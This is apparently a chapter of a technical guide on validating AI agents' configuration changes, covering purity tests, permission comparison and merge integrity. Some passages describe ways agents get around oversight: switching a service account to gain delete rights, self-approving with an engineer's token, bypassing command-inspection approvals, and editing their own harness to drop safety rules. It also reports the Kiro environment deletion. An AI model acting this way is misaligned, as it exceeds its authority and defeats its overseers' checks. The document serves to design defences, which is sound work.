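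A mismatch between a checker and the live software caused one of the largest computer outages on record. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed Windows computers around the world, disrupting hospitals and airlines. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that about 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1% of those running Windows. The update was a data file of new rules for detecting attacks, used by a CrowdStrike sensor that runs partly inside the Windows kernel. It didn't change the sensor's code.

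CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule that the company had introduced that February. A definitions file specified that rules of this type could examine 21 input values, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Before each release, a program called the Content Validator checked the new rules against the definitions file, so it also expected 21 values.

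The error stayed hidden for five months because the rules in CrowdStrike's 12 fixed automated test cases, and the first rules of this type that it released, all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule with a specific pattern in that field, and the validator accepted it. The sensor then tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20 and reached invalid memory past the end of the list. Because this happened inside the kernel, the whole computer crashed.

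Checking the rule more strictly against the definitions file wouldn't have helped, because the rule already conformed to it. A trial on a test machine with a real sensor would have exposed the fault, provided the sensor used the rule. The crash happened only when Windows next reported the kind of activity the rule examined, so a test that only loaded the file might have appeared to pass.

CrowdStrike had tested the new type this way with one rule, which passed, and relied on the validator for later ones. It now tests every new rule with a specific pattern in each field. It also checks the number of inputs whenever it builds the sensor, and the sensor now checks the length of the list before reading from it.

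### Checking with the live system's own parser

The pipeline should check the file with the same version of the parser that the live system uses. Many programs have a mode for this. The web server nginx, for example, can test a configuration file and then exit without serving any requests. The pipeline should look up which version is deployed, because a fresh download may be newer.

During a gradual release, some of the 40 instances run the old software and others the new, and all of them need to be able to read the file. The version the team would return to in a rollback also needs to be able to read it.

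The team still needs this check if it uses a Kubernetes dry run. The API server compares the file with a schema the team registered, but the web service's code reads the pool size and opens the connections. If the schema and the code differ, a file can pass the dry run and still fail in the live service, which is the same kind of problem CrowdStrike had. Generating the schema from the service's code makes such differences less likely.

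The pipeline also needs to check which settings the parser read from the file, because `maximum: 50` and `max: 050` can both load without an error and still give the wrong value. To check, it can have the service print the settings it has read before and after the edit. For the agent's change, the only difference should be that `pool.max` goes from 20 to 50.

The agent's change passes all of these checks. The file parses, 50 is a whole number between 1 and 100, the `orders` database exists, the minimum is below the maximum, the live server accepts the file, and the service reads the new value as 50. But 40 instances with 50 connections each need 2,000 in total, twice as many as the database accepts. A rule that multiplies `instances` by `max` and compares the result with the database's limit would catch this. The limit isn't in the file, so somebody would have to know about it and think to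 write the rule.

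## Checking configuration purity: no hidden actions, same result every time

The live service reads 50 from the agent's file today, but the trial in the throwaway copy is much less useful if the same file could produce a different number tomorrow or if reading it triggers another action. Engineers sometimes say they want configuration to be pure, a term from programming. A pure function's result depends only on its inputs, and computing it changes nothing else. "Configuration purity" has no settled definition, so a team that wants to check it has to choose properties it can test.

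Three properties matter most to a trial. One is that the change touches only data, such as numbers and names, and no content that a program will execute. Another concerns evaluation, the step that turns the file into final settings. Evaluation should be hermetic, meaning that it reads only the inputs the team has declared and acts on nothing, and deterministic, meaning that it gives the same result every time. The last is idempotence, which means that applying the settings twice leaves the system in the same state as applying them once. If apply(r, s) is the state that results from applying settings r to a system in state s, idempotence requires

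apply(r, apply(r, s)) = apply(r, s).

If evaluating a configuration file involves reading the clock or the network, the copy and the live system may get different settings from the same file. If evaluation also carries out actions, the check itself causes the effects the team wanted to preview. If applying the settings isn't idempotent, a copy that applies them once doesn't reliably show what will happen on a live system that reapplies them after every timeout or restart.

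### Commands inside settings

The pool size is a number, and nothing executes it. Other fields in a Kubernetes file can hold commands, such as one that starts a program or tests its health every few seconds. Google's *Configuration Specifics*, a chapter of *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), warns that strings that look like plain data can also contain complex code once a configuration format starts to fill in placeholders. The chapter's other example is a `count` field in the description of a virtual machine. The field is an instruction to make several machines, not a property of one, so a program has to interpret it.

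A practical check compares the parsed file before and after the edit and requires every changed field to be on a list of fields that hold plain values. A list of forbidden fields would be shorter, but it would miss any executable field that nobody had thought of. A change outside the permitted list may still be good, but reviewers should treat it as a change to a program. Some YAML libraries can also run code while loading a file, through special tags that create program objects. The live service, and therefore the checker, should use a loading mode that rejects those tags.

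Files that configure a coding agent need the same treatment. Depending on the harness, these files can name a command to run when a session starts, after each edit, or whenever the agent needs a helper program. An edit that adds such a command looks like a settings change, but the harness may run the command later, outside the throwaway copy and with a developer's permissions.

Instruction files are harder to classify because they are ordinary prose that a language model acts on. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a tool for testing the rules that developers leave in a repository for coding agents. The tool uses a language model to translate each rule into the one or more permissions it calls for, so a request to read a file becomes `fs.read` and a request to contact an outside service becomes `net.connect`. It then looks for permissions that the rule doesn't support and operations that the translation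 left out. A list of permissions could reveal that a reworded sentence now leads to network access, which comparing fields would not show. However, the language model may misread the sentence.

### Evaluation that depends on time or place

Suppose the agent notices that the timeouts happen only during the day. It writes a template that sets the pool to 50 from 08:00 to 20:00 and to 20 otherwise, instead of a fixed 50. The trial runs at 03:00, so the copy evaluates the template to 20, behaves as it did before, and passes. When the team deploys the change at 09:00, the live service evaluates the same file to 50, and its 40 instances try to open 2,000 connections.

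Google counts such lookups as side effects, along with changes to other systems. Its examples include consulting DNS, which translates names into network addresses, and asking for the latest version of a program. It advises evaluating the configuration first, letting people and tools examine the data, and only then allowing side effects. If a system mixes these steps, an engineer may have to reserve and pay for cloud resources just to debug a configuration file. Separating them also makes previews easy to build. mmapped.blog's *Three degrees of validity* notes that a program can offer a dry run with almost no extra work if all its validation is in one pure function.

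*A Building as a Repository* (2026) applies a similar rule to agents that edit digital models of buildings. The system runs no compiler, geometry calculations or native code when it merges an agent's proposal, so accepting a proposal can't trigger code inside it. The merge report records that none of these ran.

### Languages that restrict what a file can do

A team can test whether evaluation is hermetic, and it can also choose a configuration language, such as Starlark, that makes most violations impossible. Starlark began as Skylark, part of Google's build tool Bazel. According to Bazel's *Design of Skylark* (2017), the developers forbade input and output, including access to the date and time, and fixed the order in which a program goes through a collection of named values. The Starlark language definition also excludes random numbers. But these limits apply only to the core language.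 An application that uses Starlark can add its own functions, and a function that reads the clock would make the result vary again.

According to the Dhall project, Dhall forbids arbitrary side effects and is a total language, meaning that every program finishes. However, a Dhall file can import code from a web address, where the contents may change. The file's author can attach a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, and Dhall then rejects anything that doesn't match. The hash is optional, according to the Dhall documentation, so a pipeline should require one for every remote import.

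CUE does no input or output during ordinary evaluation. Commands go in separate files whose names end in `_tool.cue`, and only `cue cmd` runs them, so a pipeline should treat those files as code. CUE also gives the same result whatever order it combines files in. If one file sets the pool size to 20 and another sets it to 50, evaluation fails, whereas many formats would silently use the last value.

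Jsonnet, an extension of the JSON data format, has no built-in way to read the clock or the network. Outside values enter through imported files, parameters, or functions that the surrounding application adds. Jsonnet doesn't guarantee that a program will finish, but Google shows that such a guarantee would help less than one might expect. In its example, a function returns an empty list for 0 and, for any larger number, a list containing two copies of its result for the number below. Called with 100, the function finishes in theory, but only after producing 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) empty lists. The pipeline therefore needs limits on time and memory whichever language the team chooses.

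### Evaluating once and keeping the result

The copy and the live system need some different settings, such as the number of instances and the database address. The team should declare these differences as inputs. Before the trial, the pipeline can evaluate the file once for each set of inputs and save both results. The two results should differ only where the inputs do. After the merge, the team deploys the saved live result, so the configuration doesn't depend on when it is deployed.

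Google describes several versions of this arrangement. A team can store the generated settings beside their source, so a reviewer can see exactly which settings change and confirm that tidying the source changes none of them. Box, a file-storage company, does this so that its servers never have to run Jsonnet. However, generated files can be long and may contain secrets. Google more often generates the settings at build time and packages them with the program, which makes them harder to see during review. Letting the live application evaluate the source is the riskiest choice, because errors may appear only when users are depending on the application.

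### Previews that run programs

Making a Terraform plan can run code. A configuration can include an external data source, which names a program for Terraform to run on the machine that makes the plan. Terraform then uses the program's output in the configuration. The program is supposed to have no side effects, but Terraform does nothing to prevent them. If an agent's pull request adds such a source, the agent's chosen program can run as soon as the pipeline makes a plan, before anyone has approved the change. The program may also be able to use the credentials that the pipeline holds for reading the live infrastructure.

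Before it makes the plan, the pipeline should therefore search the diff for external data sources and for new modules or provider plug-ins, which can also bring in code. The plan should run in an isolated environment with read-only credentials. Terraform can save the finished plan and later apply that exact plan, but it will not apply it if its record of the infrastructure has changed in between. Saving the plan, like saving evaluated settings, means the team deploys what it examined.

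Kubernetes relies on declarations about admission controllers to keep dry runs free of side effects. In the current version of the interface, an admission webhook (a controller that runs as an outside program) must be declared either to have no side effects at all or to have none during dry runs. The server flags dry-run requests but can't verify the declaration. A badly written webhook could be declared safe but ignore the flag and still send a message or count the trial against the team's quota. A team that relies on dry runs can check for this by sending one for a harmless object and looking for such effects afterwards.

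### What idempotence tests have found

Tools such as Chef and Puppet run a list of tasks to bring machines into a described state, and they rerun the list regularly to correct drift. The list may not be idempotent even if each task is. *Rehearsal* (Shambaugh, Weiss and Guha, 2015) gives an example in which Puppet copies a file and then deletes the original. The first run succeeds, but every later run fails because the original no longer exists.

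In *Testing Idempotence for Infrastructure as Code*, Hummer, Rosenberg and colleagues (2013) tested 298 Chef cookbooks, which are packages of such tasks. They ran each cookbook in fresh containers, interrupted it at different points, restarted it, and compared the system's state before and after every task. In 3,671 test cases, they found 263 non-idempotent tasks in 92 cookbooks (31%). Scripts accounted for 90 of the 263. The 31% isn't a rate for cookbooks in general, because the researchers favoured popular cookbooks and ones with many scripts, and included several versions of some cookbooks.

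A fault in the cookbook for Tomcat, a web server, shows why the interruptions matter. Task 16 copies configuration files under the user name `tomcat`, but only if a marker file doesn't exist. Task 21 then rewrites one of the copied files under the administrator's name, and task 23 creates the marker file. Two complete runs in a row succeed because the marker file prevents the second copy. But if the first run stops after task 21 or 22, the marker file doesn't exist yet, so the restarted run repeats task 16 and fails because `tomcat` lacks permission to overwrite the administrator's file. Only 2 of the 23 test cases for this cookbook exposed the fault, and applying the configuration twice would have missed it.

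Such tests are slow. The experiment used 44 days of processor time, or about 17 minutes per test case, although running tests in parallel cut the wait to roughly five days. A later testing tool for Puppet (Hanappi, 2016) found every known idempotence problem in one set of scripts and some new bugs in a random sample.

The order of tasks can also change the result. Puppet may run tasks in any order unless the file states that one depends on another, so ten tasks with no stated dependencies have 10!, or 3,628,800, possible orders, and a trial run tests only one. Shambaugh and colleagues describe a file that removes the language Perl and installs the language Go, on a version of Ubuntu where Go needed Perl. If Puppet removes Perl first, installing Go brings Perl back, and the machine ends up with both. If it installs Go first, removing Perl removes Go as well, and the machine has neither. Puppet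 reports no error in either case, so the copy could end up with both languages and the live system with neither.

Adding a rule that Puppet must remove Perl first makes the outcome predictable but not idempotent. On a machine that has both Perl and Go, Puppet first detects that Go is installed, then removes Perl, which also removes Go. The next run finds neither, so it installs Go, which brings Perl back.

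Shambaugh and colleagues first tried applying resources in different orders in containers, which took several hours for files with fewer than ten resources. Their tool, Rehearsal, instead translates the file into logical formulas and uses a solver to search for two permitted orders that give different results. It found such orders in six of 13 real configurations. The check took less than two seconds each, and a further check for idempotence took less than one second.

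Rehearsal's analysis covers every starting state, while a test covers only those somebody sets up. But it can't analyse embedded shell scripts, and its developers picked 13 configurations without any. That leaves out a lot of what teams use. Hummer and colleagues found at least one script in 364 of 665 public Chef cookbooks. Rehearsal also relies on published lists of the files each package installs, so it misses files that a package's installation scripts create.

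### Predictable parts that interfere

*Seeking Closure in an Open World* (Couch, Hart and colleagues, 2003) uses the word "closure" for a part of a system where configuration commands have documented, predictable and lasting effects on behaviour. A combination of two closures may not be a closure. For example, the package manager `rpm` can install and remove a library, and the command `make install` can predictably install a program from its source code. But if the program uses that library, removing the library breaks the program, even though each tool still works as documented.

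Pairwise checks would catch this case, but some conflicts may involve three or more parts. With 20 parts there are 190 pairs but just over a million possible subsets, so a team can't test every subset. Couch and colleagues suggest designing the parts so that agreement between pairs is enough.

They also describe latent variables, which are facts about a system that have no visible effect until some change exposes them. In their example, the maker of a server's network card didn't matter until somebody added a second identical card and a software bug sent traffic through the wrong one. A fresh copy contains few of the latent variables that a live system has collected over the years, so an edit that is idempotent in the copy can still fail on an old server.

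### A procedure for the pool change

A pipeline can test the three properties in this order:

1. Compare the parsed file before and after the edit, and confirm that every changed field holds a plain value.
2. Make two fresh copies with no network access. Set one clock to 03:00 on a Sunday in February and the other to 14:00 on a Wednesday in July, and give the copies different machine names and time zones.
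3. Evaluate the file in both copies with the same declared inputs, and compare the hashes of the two results. Record every program that starts, every file written outside the output folder and every attempted connection.
4. Apply the result in one copy and save a description of its state. Apply it again and compare.
5. If applying the result takes several tasks, repeat the trial in fresh copies, stopping after a different task each time and starting over. Each copy should reach the same final state.

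Containers on one machine normally share its clock, so giving the two copies different times requires small virtual machines or a tool that intercepts requests for the time. The pipeline also needs to record attempted connections, because a file may look up a value and use a default if the lookup fails. With the network closed, both copies would use the default and their hashes would match, while the live system would find the real value. Any attempted connection should therefore fail the check. The pipeline should also put the settings into a standard layout before hashing them, or a harmless difference in spacing will look like a different result.

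For three versions of the agent's edit, steps 3 and 4 give these results, starting from a pool of 20:

| Edit | Result at 03:00 | Result at 14:00 | Pool after applying once | Pool after applying twice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the pool to 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | Passes |
| Set it to 50 by day and 20 by night | 20 | 50 | Not applied | Not applied | Fails, because the hashes differ |
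| Add 30 to the current pool | Add 30 | Add 30 | 50 | 80 | Fails, because the second application changes the state |

The last edit would be especially hard to notice in a trial that applied it once, because the copy would have the pool size the agent intended. On the live service, a single retry would raise the total from 2,000 connections to 3,200.

Comparing states takes some judgement, because logs, timestamps and process numbers change on every run. The comparison has to ignore them, but it can then miss real differences in whatever it ignores. Hummer and colleagues tracked things like files, permissions, users, services and open ports, and acknowledged that their tool still missed some changes. They also did not count a service moving from "starting" to "started" as a fault.

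Molecule is a tool for testing Ansible configurations. In the copy of its source code on Gemfury, the idempotence test passes if Ansible reports that the run changed nothing. This check is quick, but an author can set an Ansible task to report no change even when it makes one, so comparing the actual state before and after the run is safer.

Matching hashes from two clock settings also show only that the output is the same at those two times. A template that behaves differently on 29 February 2028 would pass unless somebody tested that date. A language that can't read the clock therefore gives a stronger guarantee than any number of trials.

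The original edit, `max: 50`, passes every step and would still exhaust the database's connections. An edit to `instances: 0` would shut the service down, but it would also pass because it is plain data, always evaluates to zero, and has the same effect whether it is applied once or twice. A line of plain data that gives the agent more permissions can be equally pure.

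## Checking that the agent was allowed to make the change

An edit that gives an agent more permissions can pass every check on syntax and purity, so the pipeline needs a separate check on authority. Many teams only write a rule about which files an agent may edit, but the check also has to establish whether the agent may make this kind of edit and whether the result gives any person or program more power than before.

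Suppose the web service's files are in a folder called `services/orders`, which the agent may edit without a reviewer. The company's access policies are in `access`, which the agent may not edit. Four possible edits come out like this:

| Edit | May the agent edit this file? | May it make this kind of edit? | Does anyone gain power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change `max: 20` to `max: 50` | Yes | Yes | No |
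| Delete the file with the pool settings | Yes | No | No |
| Change the account that the service runs under | Yes | Yes, if the agent may change any value | Yes |
| Add a right to an access policy | No | No | Yes |

A rule about folders blocks only the last of these edits.

The change of account is the one most likely to be missed. Kubernetes runs each service under the account named in the `serviceAccountName` field of the service's description. The agent changes this field from `orders-web`, which can only read settings, to `orders-admin`, which a nightly maintenance job uses to delete old database backups. Both accounts already exist and no access policy changes, but after the release the web service can delete backups. In effect the agent can too, because it writes the code that the service runs.

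### Protected paths and required reviewers

A path rule pairs a file path pattern with the people who must approve changes to matching files. On GitHub, teams keep these rules in a file called CODEOWNERS. For example, in a GitHub organisation called `example-co`, the line `/access/ @example-co/security-team` makes GitHub request a review from the security team whenever a pull request changes a file in that folder. The pull request can still be merged without the team's approval unless an administrator has also turned on the setting that blocks this.

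The CODEOWNERS file also needs protection. GitHub applies the last line that matches a file, so one new line at the bottom can make somebody else the owner of the `access` folder. GitHub reads the rules from the branch that will receive the change, so a pull request can't loosen the rules for itself, but once merged it can loosen them for later pull requests. The pipeline's own files and the tests that grade the agent's work need the same protection.

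Required review works only if the agent has its own account and no access to anyone else's. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, but it can enforce this only by comparing account names. If an agent opens a pull request from its own account and also has an engineer's access token, it can approve the change as that engineer.

Path rules can also miss files. Many programs load every settings file in a folder, with later files overriding earlier ones. If a rule protects the existing files by name, an agent can add a new file that overrides them. Protecting the whole folder is safer.

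### Rules about the kind of edit

To control the kind of edit, a pipeline must check what changed inside the file. Teams can write such rules as programs, an approach called policy as code. The pipeline describes the change as data, including who made it, which setting changed, and the old and new values. A policy engine then applies the rules and returns a decision. One widely used engine is Open Policy Agent, which contains no language model despite its name. It takes the description as JSON and the rules in a language called Rego.

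Cedar, a policy language that AWS developed, is narrower and easier to read. This Cedar rule lets an agent named `tuner` change the maximum pool size:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"tuner",
  action == Action::"changeValue",
  resource == Setting::"orders/pool.max"
)
when { context.newValue >= 1 && context.newValue <= 100 };
```

Cedar denies any request that no rule permits. If this is the only rule for `tuner`, the agent can't delete the setting or change the service's account. Cedar also has `forbid` rules, which override every `permit` rule, so a team can ban all agents from the access policies and no later `permit` rule will let one in.

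A wrong description of the change can lead to a wrong decision. The pipeline should build the description from the parsed files before and after the edit, because the agent's own summary may be wrong. For infrastructure, it should use the Terraform plan as well as the diff. If an agent renames a database's entry in a Terraform file, the diff shows only a new name, but Terraform may plan to delete the database and create an empty one. A rule against planned deletions would catch this. Pulumi, which makes a similar tool, offers ready-made packs of rules, including a check for storage that anyone on the internet can read.

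A team can also restrict the kinds of edits an agent can make while it works. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) describes a system for coding agents that share a codebase. Each agent first declares what it intends to change, and a trusted program called a broker carries out its file operations. Permission to write to a file doesn't include permission to delete or rename it, and adding to the end of a file requires a separate permission from replacing its contents. An agent can also list operations it might need later. The system grants permission for each one only when the agent first attempts it, after checking for conflicts with other agents' work.

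In a trial on six pairs of coding tasks, the version with these deferred permissions granted seven of them and blocked two edits that agents hadn't declared. Each block ended the agent's run. Nikolaev warns that six pairs are too few to compare the system with others, but the blocked runs do show that strict declarations prevent an agent from finishing a task if it fails to foresee one of the edits.

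### Comparing permissions before and after

A team can't write a rule for every indirect way to gain power, so it helps to compare the permissions themselves. Call each combination of an identity, an action, a resource and the circumstances a request, and let Allow(P) be the set of requests that policy P permits. A new policy grants nothing that the old one withheld if

Allow(new) ⊆ Allow(old).

Take one account, two actions (read and delete) and two folders (logs and backups), which makes four possible requests. The old policy has one line that allows both actions on both folders and another that denies deleting backups. In AWS, a denial overrides a permission, so

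Allow(old) = {read logs, delete logs, read backups}.

An edit that allows only reading the two folders passes, because both read requests are already in this set. An edit that removes the denial fails because it adds "delete backups", even though the diff shows only a deleted line. A policy that allows both actions on backups and none on logs also fails, even though it permits two requests instead of three, because "delete backups" is new.

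Real policies have wildcards and conditions, so the sets of requests they allow are far too large to list. AWS's IAM (Identity and Access Management) Access Analyzer handles them with a reasoning engine called Zelkova. As AWS's *Checks for validating policies* explains, Zelkova translates the policies into logical statements and gives them to solvers, programs that determine whether logical conditions can all hold at once. Here the conditions describe a request that the new policy permits and the old one doesn't. If no such request can exist, the new policy passes. The check covers every request the policies could apply to, including those that appear in no access log because nobody has ever made them.

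In rare cases the solvers can't reach an answer, and the tool then fails the policy, so a failure may be a false alarm that someone has to investigate. A pass is strong evidence that the policy satisfies the check. The tool identifies one responsible statement at a time, so a policy with three faults may need three rounds of repair. Its other checks test whether a policy allows public access or particular actions, such as deleting a database.

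AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) suggests that security teams automatically approve policies that pass these checks and spend their time on the others. This seems a good fit for agents, which submit far more changes than people can read. A person should decide whether to allow a change that fails, since a new feature may need new access.

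The team also has to choose what to compare the new policy with. If reviewers approve a small extension every week, comparing each version with the previous one shows only that week's extension. Comparing each version with a fixed policy that sets the most access the account may ever have would reveal the accumulated growth.

The analysis uses only the policies it receives. For instance, AWS notes that it can't check whether an account belongs to a particular organisation. It would also miss the service's switch from `orders-web` to `orders-admin`, because that edit doesn't alter any policy. To catch the switch, the pipeline has to identify the accounts the service uses before and after the edit and compare their policies. If AWS policies define the accounts' rights, the same tool can make that comparison, with the `orders-web` policy as the old one and the `orders-admin` policy as the new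 one.

### Who can bring about an outcome

The `orders-admin` example shows that a rule can protect a file without protecting what the file is for. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the Cordon team) therefore models authority in terms of outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace. For each outcome, it looks for every minimal sufficient coalition, which is a group of people or agents who can bring about the outcome together, but only if every member takes part.

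In the example, the agent needs approval from a member of the security team to delete the backups through the access policy, but it can delete them through the account name without anyone else. The required review of `access` therefore doesn't affect who can delete the backups.

Chen and colleagues listed 599 outcomes and applied the method to 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. For each configuration, they counted the outcomes it made possible and calculated the average size of the smallest coalition for those outcomes.

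| Configuration | Possible outcomes, of 599 | Average smallest coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asking for approval | 597 | 1.467 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, build mode | 537 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, plan mode | 537 | 1.000 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, default with model review | 552 | 2.837 |

Full access in Codex adds only two outcomes. It mainly removes the agent's need for anyone else. With approvals on, 318 outcomes require only the agent and 279 require both the agent and the user, so the average number of parties required per outcome is (318 + 2 × 279) / 597 = 1.467.

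OpenCode's plan mode restricts the main agent's file-editing tool. The restriction changes none of the 599 outcomes, because the agent can still edit files by running shell commands or delegating to another agent. Gemini CLI's plan mode removes the shell, and the number of possible outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

Adding agents doesn't necessarily add checks. Chen and colleagues also give each participant a score, averaged across outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the participant can achieve it alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it can't help. With approvals on, the Codex agent can achieve 318 of 599 outcomes alone and 279 with one partner, so it scores (318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764. If it starts a helper agent, the helper also scores 0.764 because it inherits the same permissions. This adds a second agent that can act alone, whereas a required reviewer would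 have lowered the first agent's score.

Agents could also get around some approval rules. Codex and OpenCode both inspect certain commands before running them, but Chen and colleagues found ways to achieve the same result without triggering the inspection. In Codex, a sandbox still prevented the agent from deleting files outside its workspace. OpenCode had no sandbox around its commands, so the agent no longer needed the user's approval. The team reported the problems privately to both developers in September 2026, but cautions that this doesn't mean the developers have confirmed them. An approval rule that works by recognising dangerous commands should therefore be backed by a limit on what the agent can access.

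One weakness of the method is that it counts a reviewer who approves everything without reading it as a full member of the coalition, even though the paper cites Anthropic's finding that people accept most permission prompts. The figures describe what is possible in particular versions of the software and don't estimate how likely or harmful each outcome is. If the researchers missed a route, the true smallest coalition may be smaller than they reported.

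### The Kiro interruption at Amazon

An agent with all the permissions of the person using it can disrupt a live service, as an interruption at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 shows. The Financial Times reported the interruption in February 2026, citing Amazon employees. According to a Reuters summary by Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool, make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers use to track their costs was down for 13 hours.

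Amazon replied the next day in a post called *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. The company confirmed an interruption to one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, but blamed it on a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. According to the post, any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had "a role with broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

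TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. The Financial Times also reported a second interruption involving an AI tool. In its post, Amazon called the claim that this second interruption had affected AWS entirely false. The reports of the deletion and the second incident therefore rely on accounts from unnamed employees.

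The accounts agree much more closely on permissions. Based on the employees' accounts, Techzine reported that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools that person's permissions. The engineers involved also hadn't needed a second person's approval, as they normally would have. Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review for access to production, which fits this account.

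Amazon is probably right that a person with the same role could have caused the same interruption, but giving that role to an agent can add risk. An engineer may never think of using most of an overly broad role, whereas an agent looking for any way to finish a task may try whatever works, as the PocketOS agent did with a token from an unrelated file. An agent should have its own role, with only the permissions its task needs, rather than automatically inheriting an engineer's.

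### Agents that edit their own harness

An agent that can edit its own harness may be able to change the rules that limit it. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing the harness into two layers. The agent can edit the upper layer, which starts at about 1,000 lines and contains its prompts, its tools and the code that selects what the language model sees. It can't edit the lower layer, which is about 20,000 lines and stores credentials and a history of everything the agent has done. The agent can add to the history but can't change or delete earlier entries, so a bad edit doesn't destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

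The agent can rewrite the upper layer in the middle of a task, but the new version doesn't take effect until a protected component, the guardian, accepts it. If π is the current version, π′ the proposed one and s the state of the system, the guardian computes a function G(s, π′) that equals 1 or 0. The version that runs next is

π′ if G(s, π′) = 1, and π otherwise.

Exo's default guardian checks only that the new version builds, meaning that the software can turn its source files into a working program. Suppose the agent deletes the instruction in its prompt to ask before deleting files. The new version still builds, so G equals 1 and the edit takes effect.

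Krentsel and colleagues prove that with a better guardian, one for which G equals 1 only for versions with some property C, every later version has C when it takes effect, provided the first version has C. This holds however many edits the agent makes. C could be that a version has no permissions beyond a fixed limit, which is the set-inclusion test again. The proof covers each version only at the moment it takes effect. The agent's memory is stored separately, and the agent can update it without going through the guardian, so a note in memory could still change how an approved version behaves.

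The paper's appendix lists other limits. The guarantees hold only if every operation on protected data goes through the lower layer, and Exo's development configuration, which leaves much of the system writable, doesn't enforce this. If a new version builds and then hangs, something outside it must be able to stop it and start an older one. Exo keeps credentials out of the agent's files, but they can still reach the language model if one of its tools has permission to read them. Returning to an earlier version doesn't undo anything the agent has done in outside services.

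The reason to accept these risks is that self-editing can save a lot of money. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, Exo passed 96.9% of the test tasks at an average cost of $0.141 each. The same agent without the ability to edit itself also passed 96.9%, at $0.359 each. In one long run in an online game, Exo edited itself 16 times, which would be a lot of interruptions if a person had to approve each edit. The experiments measured cost, speed and success at the tasks, and they didn't test whether a guardian would stop a harmful edit. (Whether an edit makes the agent better on average is a separate matter, which takes a statistical test.)

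Letting an agent add checks on its own work is safer than letting it weaken or remove them. *StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that follows a runbook, a file that lists the stages of a task and the checks the agent must pass before moving to the next stage. If the runbook permits it, the agent can add stricter checks during a task, for example after finding a risk the runbook's author hadn't foreseen. Weakening or deleting an existing check "should require a privileged policy decision", which the agent can't make for itself.

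This asymmetry exists because a result must pass the old checks as well as any new one the agent adds, so an added check can't let through anything the old checks would have stopped. This assumes that a check only tests things. In StateM, a check can run a command, and Qin and colleagues warn that the commands attached to a runbook have the permissions of the computer they run on. A pipeline should therefore treat a new check that runs a command as new code.

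It can also be hard to tell whether an edit strengthens or weakens a runbook. If an agent replaces a command that runs the tests with a checkbox for confirming that they passed, the number of checks stays the same, but one now relies on the agent's word instead of a test result. A simple rule is to let the agent add checks but require approval for any edit that changes or removes one. Since the runbook is an ordinary text file, something outside it has to enforce the rule, such as file permissions or a guardian.

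### Merging exactly what passed

The results of all these checks apply only to the version of the change that was checked. Suppose a reviewer approves an agent's pull request at 14:00, the agent adds another commit at 14:05, and the pipeline merges the branch at 14:10. The merged code then includes a commit that the reviewer never saw. GitHub has a setting that cancels approvals when new commits arrive, but a team has to turn it on. The same problem can occur inside the pipeline if the files change after the permission check reads them and before the merge step reads them again.

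Before checking the agent's work, Claim Plane takes a snapshot of its files and saves the change as a single patch, along with the patch's hash. The list of changed files comes from the same snapshot, and the tests run on the snapshot but can't alter it. If everything passes, the system applies the saved patch without going back to the agent's folder, where the files may have changed since the snapshot.

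The same patch can have a different effect if the files around it have changed. Suppose the pipeline approves an edit that moves the service to another account, because both accounts have the same permissions. If the security team then removes some rights from the service's current account before the merge, the approved edit would give the service those rights back. Claim Plane therefore ties each change to the exact version of the project that the agent started from. A pipeline that does the same can compare the permissions again whenever that version is no longer the latest.

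Claim Plane can control only the edits that go through its broker. An agent that can write directly to the main branch or the live system bypasses the snapshot and every check attached to it. As at Amazon, the merge rules matter only if the agent has no permission to make changes any other way.

The pool change passes all of these checks. The agent may edit files in `services/orders`, the Cedar rule permits any maximum pool size from 1 to 100, and nobody gains a permission, because the service's account and all policies stay the same. The pipeline saves the patch and its hash, and the change goes on to the tests. However, no authority rule limits the total number of connections that 40 pools may open.

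## Running the changed system on tests and copied traffic

After the permission checks, the pipeline runs the changed software by starting two instances of the web service in the throwaway copy, each with a pool of 50 connections, and sending them requests. The requests can come from a test suite, a recording of past user requests, or a live feed of current ones. Recordings are more realistic than test suites, and live feeds are more realistic still, but they also take more work to set up safely.

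### Tests that somebody wrote

A unit test runs a small piece of code and replaces everything around it with mocks, which are scripted stand-ins much like the copy's stubs. Mocks make results repeatable, but they also hide some bugs, as Facebook (2021) points out. For example, a mock database usually accepts every connection, so a test would pass whether the connection pool was set to 50 or 5,000.

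An integration test runs the service with some of the real components it connects to, such as a database branch. An end-to-end test follows a user's request through to the final result, including any records the system changes. Teams often write few tests of speed or resilience. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites research that found only 7 to 8% of the tests in open-source agent projects cover areas such as security, performance or behaviour when another service fails. If the web service's test suite is similar, it may have no test for the timeouts that the agent's change is meant to fix.

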